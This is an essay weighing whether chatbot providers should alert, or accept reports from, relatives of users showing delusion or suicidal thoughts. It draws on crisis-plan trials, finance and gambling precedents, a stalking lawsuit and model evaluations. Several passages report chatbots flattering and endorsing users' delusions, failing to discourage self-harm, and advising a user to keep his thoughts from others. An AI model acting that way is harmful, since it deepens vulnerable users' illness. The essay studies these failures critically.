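No other large provider appears to offer adults anything like Trusted Contact as of December 2026. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, comes closest to letting users plan ahead. When a separate detection system picks up signs of distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a banner offers helplines and a link to a safety plan. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes the plan as a short guide that users write, ideally when they feel steadier, listing their warning signs, what helps them cope and whom they can contact. Users make it on the website of Koko, a separate non-profit, which does not see their conversations. But users must contact those people themselves, and someone who believes he has found a cosmic truth has no reason to open the plan.

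Google has concentrated on what Gemini itself does. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a one-touch link to crisis hotlines that stays visible for the rest of a conversation once it appears. It also reports that Google has trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs and to gently separate "subjective experience from objective fact". This training addresses delusions directly, which OpenAI's contact feature does not, but it involves only the user and Gemini. Google does appear to be building self-harm alerts for parents of children who use Gemini, according to *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026).

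Meta already alerts parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account, after staff have checked each flagged chat. For adults, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes only a plan to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests an imminent risk of suicide. Meta had apparently not announced a launch of this plan by December. In 2025, it made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services over posts on Facebook and Instagram. Under the plan, the police might come to the home of an adult in danger when a call from a friend would have been enough.

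Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, promised in 2024 to show a suicide hotline pop-up in some cases when it detected talk of suicide or self-harm (Axios, *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024). It has no known feature for alerting a contact chosen by an adult user.

The law may partly explain why hotlines are so common. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A company can meet that requirement without knowing who a user's friends are.

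### What crisis plans have achieved

Psychiatric advance directives and joint crisis plans provide the best evidence on whether instructions people give while well make a difference later. A patient writes an advance directive, which often names someone who should make decisions or be contacted. In a joint crisis plan, the patient and the treating team agree on what should happen in a relapse, and a facilitator usually helps them write it.

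In an early British trial, Henderson and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 160 people with psychotic illness or bipolar disorder either to make a joint crisis plan or to receive standard care. Over the next 15 months, 13% of those with a plan were compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of the others. Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) ran a larger trial with 569 people and found almost no difference (18% with a plan, 20% without). Many clinicians in the larger trial had engaged poorly with the plans, which suggests that a written plan does little if the people meant to use it don't take it seriously.

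A French trial by Tinland and colleagues (2022) had more success. Its 394 participants had schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder. Peer workers who had lived with mental illness helped one group write advance directives. Over the next year, 27% of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. Together, the trials support advance planning, but they don't isolate the effect of naming a contact. Participants also talked through past crises with someone who knew about them. That conversation may have helped as much as the document, and ChatGPT's settings menu offers no equivalent to it.

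Few psychiatric patients complete an advance directive unless someone helps them. Swanson and colleagues (2006) interviewed about 1,000 psychiatric outpatients in five American cities. Only 4% to 13% in each city had completed a directive, though 66% to 77% wanted one if they could get help. In a separate trial the same year, Swanson's group offered patients a session with a trained facilitator. Of those offered a session, 61% completed a directive, compared with 3% of patients who received only written information and referrals. An optional setting for choosing a contact, which users must find for themselves, is more like the written information than the facilitated session.

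### Brokerages and universities

American stockbrokers ask nearly all their individual customers to name a trusted contact. Rule 4512 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has required firms to make a reasonable effort to get this information since February 2018. Customers may decline and still open an account. If they name someone, the firm may contact that person about possible financial exploitation or to ask about matters such as the customer's health.

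Under FINRA's Rule 2165, a firm may put a temporary hold on a payment or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The firm must notify the trusted contact within two business days, unless it suspects that the contact is the exploiter. The first hold can last up to 15 business days, and extensions can bring the total to 55.

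A chatbot provider could copy the routine question and the exception for a suspect contact. It might also copy the hold, perhaps by closing a delusional conversation and starting a new one while it waits for the friend to respond. But the comparison partly fails, because a broker usually has a single event to examine, such as a pensioner's order to send $80,000 to a stranger, and can undo a hold by releasing the money. A chatbot provider has no such event to examine when a user slides into delusion, and it can't take back what an alert has disclosed.

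British universities face a problem closer to OpenAI's, since their students are adults and many live away from home for the first time. In 2018, after a series of student suicides, the University of Bristol began asking students at registration whether it could contact a person of their choice if it had serious concerns about their wellbeing. More than nine in ten agreed in the first year. In a 2019 survey by Advance HE and the Higher Education Policy Institute, 66% of UK students thought a university should be able to contact a parent or guardian about their mental health in extreme circumstances, and another 15% thought it should be able to in any circumstances.

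Bristol's scheme shows that healthy young adults will name someone when an institution asks them directly. But a university has tutors and wellbeing staff who can meet the student before they call anyone, and students may trust their university more than they trust an AI company. High enrolment also doesn't show that the calls help.

### People who never expected to need a contact

This position's main weakness is that the people who most need a contact may be the least likely to name one. About 61% of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were having their first psychotic episode. Someone who has never been psychotic has little reason to plan for psychosis, and may not know that a chatbot could make a delusion worse.

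The feature suits people with a diagnosis much better. Futurism has reported on several users who had managed a mental illness for years before a crisis involving ChatGPT. One of them, John Jacquez, who has schizoaffective disorder and is suing OpenAI, told the magazine that he "never would've touched" ChatGPT had he known it could reinforce delusions. Someone like him might well name a contact if OpenAI warned him of that risk and the alerts covered delusions.

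The crisis-plan trials have the same bias. Henderson's, Thornicroft's and Tinland's groups all recruited people who had recently been in hospital and so had a past crisis to learn from. Their results can't show what advance planning would do for a student who has never seen a psychiatrist.

The provider could ask every user to name a contact at sign-up. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer Trusted Contact to all users "when they are not yet in an emergency". Bristol's experience suggests that many would accept. But asking at sign-up would weaken the claim that an alert carries out the user's considered wish, because someone who fills in a box on the way to asking about a recipe has hardly thought about what they want to happen if they become psychotic. The provider could strengthen that claim by showing the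 exact message a contact would receive, asking separately about suicide and losing touch with reality, and checking once a year that the name is still right.

Another reply is to wait for the first mild signs before asking the user to choose a contact. OpenAI does something like this for suicide. Raila told NPR that when ChatGPT detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress in a typed conversation, it "may" suggest setting up a contact. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that this will persuade people who have never told anyone about such thoughts, because many of them believe they are a burden on others. Delusions create a different obstacle, because by the time the signs are clear, the user may distrust the obvious candidates and is no longer choosing while well.

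But the interval can be long enough for the system to ask whom it may contact. Irwin already believed in his discovery when he told ChatGPT that a talk with his mother had "grounded" him. He might have agreed at that point to let ChatGPT contact her if he stopped sleeping. Gavalas might have named his father as a contact in his first days with Gemini, before it allegedly described his father as a foreign asset.

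Providers could also decide when to ask about a trusted contact based on how someone uses the chatbot, without having to judge the person's state of mind. Anyone who asks a chatbot for something like therapy is already thinking about their mental health, so the question would make sense to them then. The Danish student's delusions developed in the weeks after he uploaded his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. If OpenAI had asked him about a trusted contact when he made that request, the question would have reached him before he became deluded, or very early on.

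A user might decline to name anyone. Some people confide in a chatbot precisely because they don't want anyone they know to hear what they say, as Sophie Rottenberg apparently did, and a rule of advance consent has to respect that. The provider would then have nobody to alert, even if the user's family had noticed the change and was looking for a way to tell the company.

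## The case for hearing from relatives without telling them anything

Jacob Irwin's mother knew by 18 May 2025 that her son believed he had made a great discovery. Supporters of letting relatives report concerns think she should have been able to tell OpenAI, and that the company should have acted on her message without telling her anything about him. They argue that a provider needs the user's consent to tell a relative what the user has written, but not to listen to the relative, because listening breaks no confidence. Psychiatrists make the same distinction when they take a worried father's call without confirming that his son is their patient.

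On this view, the provider wouldn't even reveal whether the user has an account. Suppose a woman has assured her husband she has given up her companion chatbot. The provider would expose her if it told him it was looking into her account. It would therefore send the same reply to every report, including reports about people who have never used the product.

A relative can also provide context that is missing from the conversations. A reviewer who reads about a secret resistance movement may think the user is writing a novel, and Google described Jonathan Gavalas's conversations as fantasy role play. A relative can tell the reviewer that the user isn't writing a novel and has just quit his job. Unlike a trusted contact feature, a reporting channel could also help users who never named a contact.

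### From report to response

The relative would first give the user's name, the email address or phone number the account probably uses, and a description of what has changed. An observation such as "He has slept three hours a night since Sunday and keeps emailing us his theory" would help more than a diagnosis such as "he is psychotic", because a reviewer can compare the observation with the account. The provider would then look for a matching account, but would sometimes fail to identify it because people share names and use work addresses their families don't know.

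If the provider found the account, a trained person would read enough of the recent conversations to check whether they matched the report. OpenAI already has staff who do similar work on possible violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), these reviewers assess a flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and most enforcement stays between the company and the user. But they look for broken rules and signs of danger. A user who believes they have cured a disease isn't breaking a rule, so reviewers of family reports would need some clinical training.

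The mildest response would be to switch the user to a less agreeable model, whose replies would challenge the belief instead of elaborating on it. The provider could also turn off the chatbot's memory, so that a delusion built up in one conversation would not carry over into the next. It could enforce breaks, since OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and breaks might also help the user sleep. It could show crisis resources, though these do little for someone who doesn't recognize that they are ill. Suspension would be the last resort. There is little evidence yet on whether any of these measures shortens a delusional episode.

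### Jane Doe's report to OpenAI

The best-documented outside report came from a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe. She is the user's former girlfriend and says he stalked her, so she wrote as an alleged victim, not as a relative. The following allegations come from Edelson PC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which her lawyers filed in San Francisco that April. Doe had not seen the man's chat logs when she sued. She relied on documents he had sent her and emails to OpenAI on which he had blind-copied her.

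After months of heavy ChatGPT use, the man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, came to believe that he had cured sleep apnoea and that powerful forces were watching him. In July 2025, Doe urged him to see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT had rated him a "level 10 in sanity". ChatGPT also wrote dozens of mock psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%.

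On 28 August, OpenAI deactivated the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day, it restored the account and apologised. According to the complaint, a human member of the safety team reversed the decision, though the email it quotes includes neither a name nor a reason. The man then asked for his paid subscription back and included a link to one of the reports about Doe. OpenAI's staff told him to check that he was logged into the right account. After he replied that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers too fast to read them, OpenAI restored the subscription.

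Doe wrote to OpenAI on 13 November. She gave the man's name and email address, described the reports and the harassment, said ChatGPT was feeding his "reality-distorting beliefs", and asked for a permanent ban. The next day, someone who signed only "Jomar" called her message "extremely serious and troubling" and told her OpenAI was reviewing it. She heard nothing more. The man then left her threatening voicemails, and in January 2026 police arrested him on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was later found incompetent to stand trial.

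Doe's message contained almost everything a reviewer would need, and OpenAI could compare it with its own August ban and the man's frantic emails. If her account is right, OpenAI had plenty of information and failed to act on it, a problem that a form for relatives would not have fixed.

Some of the evidence is weaker than the complaint suggests. It faults OpenAI for restoring an account that contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but Doe knows of that title from a screenshot the man sent her about four weeks after the restoration, and the conversation may have begun after the account was restored. Another title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", sounds murderous, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) suggests that it referred to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnoea suffocates her fetus. Eugene Volokh,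 the law professor who wrote the post, calls this guesswork, but one of the man's papers was about that theory. Someone who knew him could have explained the title to a reviewer, so a report from outside can prevent a false alarm as well as alert the company to real danger.

In April 2026, a court ordered the man's release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI to close his account, tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT, warn other possible victims and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed only to suspend his accounts and take steps against new ones, according to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the suspension and said the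 company was reviewing her claims.

In April, OpenAI acted on the account and kept the conversations private, which is close to what supporters of inward reports recommend. That wasn't enough for Doe, who wanted to know what the man was planning. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers. Supporters can accept disclosure ordered by a judge, because they object to a company deciding alone to disclose. But the order came five months after Doe's report, and a person under threat may not be able to wait that long. The position therefore needs an exception for danger to others, like OpenAI's existing policy of notifying the police of an imminent and credible risk.

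The order also raised a free speech question. OpenAI argued that barring the man from ChatGPT for any purpose would be too broad, and Volokh was troubled that the court had restricted someone who wasn't there to respond. He sees no such constitutional problem if OpenAI decides on its own to cut off a user. A provider can therefore act on a report more freely than a court can, so it matters more that the user can appeal.

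### Where families can turn now

Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against his will. Brisson had looked for help and found little, according to Michigan Public (2026). By January 2026, his support group had around 200 members. Futurism's *Reality Check* describes some members as "spiralers", who had experienced delusions themselves, and others as "friends and family".

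Public accounts of relatives contacting a provider are scarce. The closest one from the Human Line Project is about a user, Allan Brooks, who wrote to OpenAI about his own experience. Brooks explicitly described psychological harm. According to the marketing blog Winsome Marketing, OpenAI replied by suggesting that he adjust his personalisation settings, a reply that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has criticised. Brooks could at least quote his own chats, while a relative who has never seen the chats would have less to show a support worker.

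OpenAI's public form, *Report Content*, is for policy violations and illegal material, and asks for links to the content where available. OpenAI's list of what people can report includes conversations, shared links, adverts and forum posts, but not concern about a person. To report a conversation inside ChatGPT, someone has to tap a button under the message, which a mother can't do without her son's phone. OpenAI's separate forms for users in the UK and Australia are for complaints about whether the company complies with online safety law.

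The terms of the Report Content form would suit a family channel fairly well. Under them, OpenAI keeps reports confidential between itself and the sender, acknowledges them, and tells the owner of the content if it takes action. OpenAI would mainly need to add an option for reporting concern about a person and have staff who answer. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used the form to report 20 harmful ChatGPT responses. The group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks. That result is not encouraging, though OpenAI might treat a family's message differently, since those reports concerned the chatbot's output.

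Even a trusted contact, whom the user has chosen, has no obvious way to write back to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises a contact who can't reach the user to try another trusted person, or the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. Crisis lines can't pass on the contact's concerns either, because they have no way to report to OpenAI. Trusted contacts would be the easiest group to give a way to reply, because OpenAI already knows who they are and which account they are worried about. It could put a reply link in the original invitation.

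### Barring a relative from gambling

Casinos and betting companies have more experience with families who want them to act against an adult customer's wishes. Under third-party exclusion, a relative can apply to have a person banned from gambling.

Singapore has a particularly formal version, which the National Council on Problem Gambling describes in *Apply Family Exclusion Order*. A spouse, child, parent or sibling applies for the order, with evidence such as pawn tickets, bank statements or police reports. A committee usually hears the case about two weeks later. The gambler receives a summons, learns who applied, and may consent or object. An order can cover casinos, jackpot rooms in private clubs and the Singapore Pools online betting service. If serious harm has occurred and more is imminent, the council can impose a provisional order before the hearing.

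Australian schemes vary by state and venue. At clubs in New South Wales, a counsellor speaks separately and privately with the relative, the gambler and the club, and any ban lasts 12 months. ClubsNSW's *Family Initiated Exclusion* (2023) advises clubs not to reveal that the concern came from the family. Crown Perth's *Third Party Exclusion* requires a declaration signed before an authorised witness, a recent photograph and supporting evidence. In Queensland, venue staff first establish how the applicant knows the gambler and whether the applicant is acting in the gambler's best interests, according to the state government's *Venue-initiated exclusion flowchart*.

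Singapore tells a gambler which relative applied to have him banned, while the New South Wales clubs try to keep the relative's identity from him. Singapore's rule is fairer when a ban rests mainly on the relative's evidence, because the gambler can respond to that evidence. The clubs' rule better protects the relative from anger at home. A chatbot provider can follow the clubs' rule more safely than a casino could, because it has evidence of its own. If a mother reported her son to OpenAI and it restricted his account because of what he had written, it could show him the passages and let him dispute them without mentioning her. But this is fair only if her report does no more than prompt a review and the conversations themselves justify the restriction.

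We know much less about how well these schemes work than about their rules. Gambling Help Online's *Are you thinking about having a family member or friend banned* argues that exclusion can help people who are unable or unwilling to ban themselves, which is plausible but not a measured result. GambleAware's *Is It Possible To Ban Or Exclude Someone Else From Gambling?* notes that relatives in New South Wales can apply to casinos and clubs for a ban, but not to pubs. Someone banned from a club can therefore still gamble at a pub, and a user whom OpenAI suspends can switch to Gemini even more easily. Milder measures may work better, since a user who keeps his account has less reason to switch.

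### Checking whether a report is true

A provider can't easily tell whether a message comes from a worried sister or a vindictive former partner. It could require a witnessed declaration, as Crown Perth does, but that would delay an urgent report by days. A better safeguard is to base the response on what the account shows. A false report would then usually lead only to a stranger reading some of the user's conversations.

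The user still loses some privacy, which the claim that listening breaches no confidence leaves out. His sister learns nothing, but her message gives the company's staff a reason to read things he thought were private. The company could limit this by having software check the account first and letting staff open it only if the software finds signs of delusion. But software is most likely to miss delusions that look like fiction or science, which are also the ones a relative can best explain. A detailed report, with dates and copies of the user's own messages, might therefore justify a human review even when the software finds nothing, though a vague report would not.

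Many relatives would never send a report, because they wouldn't know that a chatbot was involved or wouldn't see a reason to worry. Sophie Rottenberg's parents didn't know until after her death, and Joel Gavalas knew but saw no cause for alarm.

### When the relative hears nothing back

Doe (2026), in *Doe Declaration and Exhibits A G*, states that OpenAI replied to her but "evidently took no action". She had to infer this from what she could see. Under a strict rule of silence, relatives could not tell whether a company had acted discreetly or ignored their message. A father might wait for the provider to act when he should be calling a doctor, and the provider would face little risk if it did nothing.

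The provider could address both problems without identifying any user. For the first, its acknowledgement could tell every sender plainly that they will never learn the outcome and shouldn't rely on the company, and could list local crisis services. For the second, the provider could publish how many reports it receives, how quickly staff read them and how often the reports change something, and let an outside auditor check a sample.

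Even if the company tells relatives nothing, they may still learn something from what it does. If a mother writes to OpenAI about her son, and two days later he complains that ChatGPT has forgotten everything about him, she can guess that her report had an effect. She probably already knew that he used ChatGPT, but now she can also infer that something in his conversations worried the company.

### When the chatbot suddenly changes

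A man who believes that ChatGPT is conscious and loves him might suddenly find its replies cool and doubtful and its memory of him gone. He could decide that the company has imprisoned his companion and set out to rescue her, much as Gavalas allegedly did when he drove to Miami. The man in Doe's suit treated the loss of his account as a false accusation and demanded compensation. Her lawyers argue that OpenAI reinforced his belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong by restoring the account with an apology. OpenAI both removed and restored his access abruptly, without explaining either decision in any detail.

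A provider could lower this risk by introducing mild changes one at a time and telling the user about each. It might write that it has turned off memory and added breaks because long conversations can make an idea seem more certain than it is. This explanation is true and doesn't mention a report. If the user asks whether someone reported him, the provider can tell him what it tells everyone, that it never discusses what prompts a review.

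A suspicious man may blame his mother whether or not she wrote, and she may live with him. The form should warn relatives of this before they send anything. It could also ask whether the sender would be in danger if the user guessed who had written, so the reviewer can consider this when deciding how quickly to act and how visible the change should be.

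## The case for leaving relatives out

People who would leave relatives out think a company should neither alert a user's family nor act on their reports. When a mother reports her son to OpenAI, a stranger reads his conversations and his chatbot may start to behave differently, even if she learns nothing. Those who object to this hold that an adult's conversations are his own business, however strange his ideas, and that a company worried about him should tell only him. They think it should also make its chatbot safer and help him reach someone he trusts.

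Few people have argued specifically for leaving relatives out. Most civil-liberties writing on chatbots is about reporting users to the police, and much of it followed the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by a user whom OpenAI had banned but not reported. The arguments about privacy and candour also apply to contacting relatives, though hearing from a relative is less frightening than a police visit.

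### When a strange belief is not an illness

An adult doesn't need her family's permission to join a sect, give her savings to a guru or spend ten years on a perpetual motion machine. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions and bars anyone from concluding otherwise merely because a decision is unwise.

The content of a belief is also a poor guide to illness. Peters and colleagues (1999) gave a questionnaire about unusual beliefs to Hare Krishnas, Druids and psychiatric inpatients with delusions. The Hare Krishnas and Druids accepted about as many of the beliefs as the inpatients did, with similar conviction, but the beliefs distressed and preoccupied them much less. A provider can see what a user believes more clearly than how he is coping, though it can see some signs of distress, such as the flood of messages Jacob Irwin sent.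 The finding is therefore a strong argument against alerts based on what someone believes, and a weaker one against a rule that waits for signs of rapid worsening.

Some people who have had psychosis make a similar point. The Hearing Voices Network, a self-help movement, accepts spiritual explanations of voices alongside medical ones, and some of its members have lived with voices for years without wanting treatment. If one of them told ChatGPT about a voice she has heard since childhood, the software could easily mistake her for someone in a first episode of psychosis. Her brother would learn little from an alert except that a company thinks she is ill.

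A psychiatrist unsure whether a user was losing touch with reality would ask about her sleep, any drugs she took and what other people in her church believe. The AI provider has only the text of her chats. It also owes her less discretion than a doctor would. Christakis (2026) points out in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that chatbots feel private although nothing like professional secrecy governs them.

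An AI system can raise concerns about a user's mental health early, on little evidence. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional man developing psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the conversation as a clinical matter on day three and advised him to step away from the chatbot. By then he had said only that he was stressed, that his adverts seemed to match his conversations, and that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices. The script did go on to depict psychosis, but a tired person who had been reading about data brokers could have sent the same three messages. Such an early warning does little harm as advice to the user, but it could harm him a lot if it were sent to his sister.

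### Scanning everyone to find a few

To find users who are losing touch with reality, a provider also has to scan the conversations of people who aren't. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% is right, about 9,993 of every 10,000 people whose chats the software checked in a week would show no sign of psychosis or mania. Only 0.01% of messages show such signs, according to OpenAI figures quoted in the published version of the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*.

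Michael Geist (2026), who teaches law at the University of Ottawa, warns that making companies legally responsible for reporting what users write in private would encourage corporate surveillance. He told BetaKit, in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, that people would hesitate to have Google monitor their emails and report on them. In Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a Canadian civil-liberties group argues that the bill's penalties, which can reach 3% of a company's global revenue, give companies a strong incentive to disclose too much. A legal duty to alert relatives could have the same effect if it penalized companies for missing alerts but not for sending needless ones.

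The health ethicist Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working*, objects that such schemes regulate the people who use AI rather than the AI itself. In a policy brief, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy likewise prefers rules for how companies design and test chatbots to reporting, which starts only when harm is already close.

Leaving relatives out wouldn't end the scanning of conversations, because providers already scan for self-harm and violence, and a chatbot has to detect a delusion to respond well to it. But it can limit who finds out. If the chatbot's assessment affects only its next reply, no employee has to read the conversation and no relative is told about it.

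### The disability-rights argument

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Organisations of people with psychiatric histories helped to negotiate the convention. In 2014 the committee that monitors it went further and concluded that a state may never deny someone legal capacity because of poor decision-making ability. The committee said states should help people make their own decisions and stop appointing others to decide for them. If nobody can establish what a person wants, it said, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests.

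Article 22 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities protects the privacy of disabled people's health information on an equal basis with others. On this reasoning, it is discriminatory to alert relatives about psychosis but not about other equally serious risks. A man who tells ChatGPT that he is drinking a bottle of whisky a day may be in more danger than a woman who thinks she is a prophet, yet hardly anyone proposes that OpenAI contact his wife.

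The convention binds states, not companies, and the United States has signed but never ratified it. Many psychiatrists also reject the committee's reading. Freeman and colleagues (2015) argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that this reading would leave some severely ill people without treatment and so damage other rights, including the right to health. The convention also doesn't favour leaving everybody out. Alerting a contact the user has chosen is close to the kind of support the committee wants, and autonomy is a weak objection to an alert the user asked for. Someone who opposes even those alerts needs other grounds, such as the scanning or the provider's poor judgement.

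People who have had psychosis also disagree about when intervention is justified. Elyn Saks, an American law professor who has schizophrenia, defends a broad right to refuse psychiatric treatment in *Refusing Care* (2002). But she would allow more intervention in a first psychotic break, when the person has no experience of the illness or its treatment to judge by. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were having a first break.

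### Whether users would stop confiding

Like Laura Reiley, Bélisle-Pipon worries that vulnerable people may stop confiding in chatbots that can report them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, predicts the same effect from government access to chats. An experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2014) suggests why. People talked to an on-screen interviewer, and those who believed software ran it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person controlled it.

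Users have started to realize that what they type can reach other people. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* described the arrest of a Florida woman who had used Claude like a diary. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, and a person then reviewed them. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she faces a second-degree felony charge. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the case, which concerned violence rather than psychosis.

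Nobody has yet studied whether such reports make other users more guarded, as Bélisle-Pipon acknowledges. The nearest evidence comes from therapy. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Most other states later adopted versions of the rule, some requiring therapists to give a warning and others only permitting it. Because states made these changes at different times, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, could compare homicide rates before and after each change, using data from 1981 to 2003. Edwards found that mandatory laws raised homicides by about 5%. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), puts the increase at 0.4, which on the usual scale is per 100,000 people a year.

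Edwards's explanation is that patients hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and that therapists turn dangerous patients away, so these patients go untreated. In the surveys he cites, 25% of therapists in 1978 said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts, and 60% in 1993 said patients were more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters generally. He adds that therapists had a motive to exaggerate, because the laws exposed them to lawsuits.

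A 5% rise in homicides is surprisingly large. Edwards mentions a British estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, killings by this group would have had to rise by half to produce that increase, unless the law had kept many of the additional killers out of treatment altogether. Edwards also didn't measure what patients told their therapists, so his figures can't confirm that silence was the cause.

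Studies of teenagers deal with families more directly. Reddy and colleagues (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. Of these girls, 59% said they would stop using all the clinics' sexual health services, or delay or drop some of them, if the clinics had to tell parents that their daughters wanted contraceptives. Cheng and colleagues (1993) surveyed about 1,300 high-school students in Massachusetts, and a quarter said they would forgo health care in some situations if their parents might find out.

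In an experiment by Ford and colleagues (1997), 562 Californian teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. Of those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 67% were willing to come back, against 53% of those who heard no promise. Willingness was lower when the promise had stated exceptions (62%) than when it was unconditional (72%). This second comparison is more relevant here, because an alert to relatives would be such an exception. Like a survey, though, the experiment recorded only what the teenagers expected to do, since they were imagining the visit.

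All these studies assume that confiding does a person good. A patient who stops talking to a therapist loses treatment, but a user who stops discussing delusions with a chatbot that agrees with them may be better off. Stopping is a serious loss only if the chatbot would have helped. That loss would probably fall mainly on users who still have insight, because they are the most likely to read a privacy notice and worry about it, while someone who believes ChatGPT is a divine messenger may keep telling it everything.

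### What the chatbot would do instead

Supporters of leaving relatives out still want something done when a user becomes deluded. Clinicians try to acknowledge a patient's feelings without agreeing with his beliefs, an approach that Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, call "non-collusive empathy". An AI system taking this approach might have told the Danish student who thought he had to protect Europe from tariffs that this sounded like a frightening responsibility, that there was no evidence for the resistance movement, and that ideas which grow so fast during a stressful time can be a sign of illness.

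The chatbot would then ask whom he trusted and offer to help him write to that person. He might choose his mother, an old friend or his thesis supervisor, and he would send the message himself or decide not to. ChatGPT did the opposite when it advised him to keep his thoughts from people who wouldn't understand.

In August 2025, ChatGPT fell far short of this standard. For the JAMA Network study, Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 prompts with psychotic content and 79 neutral ones of similar length and style. They entered each prompt into three versions of ChatGPT, which produced 474 replies. Clinicians rated each reply from 0 (completely appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate) without knowing which version had produced it. In one prompt, the user claimed that a cosmic council had appointed them to guide humanity. According to the psychiatrist David Gratzer, ChatGPT called this an "incredible—and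 profound—calling" and suggested priorities.

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that the free version's replies to psychotic prompts had 43 times the odds of a worse rating than its replies to neutral ones. With GPT-5 Auto, the paid default, the odds were nine times as high. These are ratios of odds, so they don't mean that bad replies were 43 or nine times as frequent. The estimate for the free version is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 113. But the free version gave the worst replies, which is bad news for anyone who relies on the chatbot.

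Some newer models are much less likely to confirm a user's delusions. Aquilina and colleagues simulated 4,200 conversations with users in growing distress, some of them deluded. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for four models that anyone can download. When asked, the weaker models rated users' distress about equally well whether or not the users were deluded. But the weakest of them were much less likely to direct users to help when the distress was part of a delusion.

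These conversations ran for only 16 turns, and delusions usually take far longer to develop. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls et al., 2026) tested five models in conversations of up to 116 turns. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini posed the most risk, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 the least.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real chats from 18 people who had come to psychological harm. Each model received an excerpt and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.4 showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing the user's belief, in 15.6% of replies, against about 50% for GPT-4o and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer or larger models weren't reliably safer. Longer histories also made replies worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, rising to 41% with 350 earlier messages added. The excerpts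 came from conversations that had gone badly, so an ordinary user would see fewer such replies. But the test left out the memory features that carry a delusion from one chat to the next.

A model can also recognise that a user is ill without encouraging them to use it less. In the 30-day script, both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually treated the man as unwell, but neither ever advised him to step back from using it. Claude Opus 4.5 offered him warm support and told him on 23 of the 30 days to take a break from the chatbot. Four other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated him as ill.

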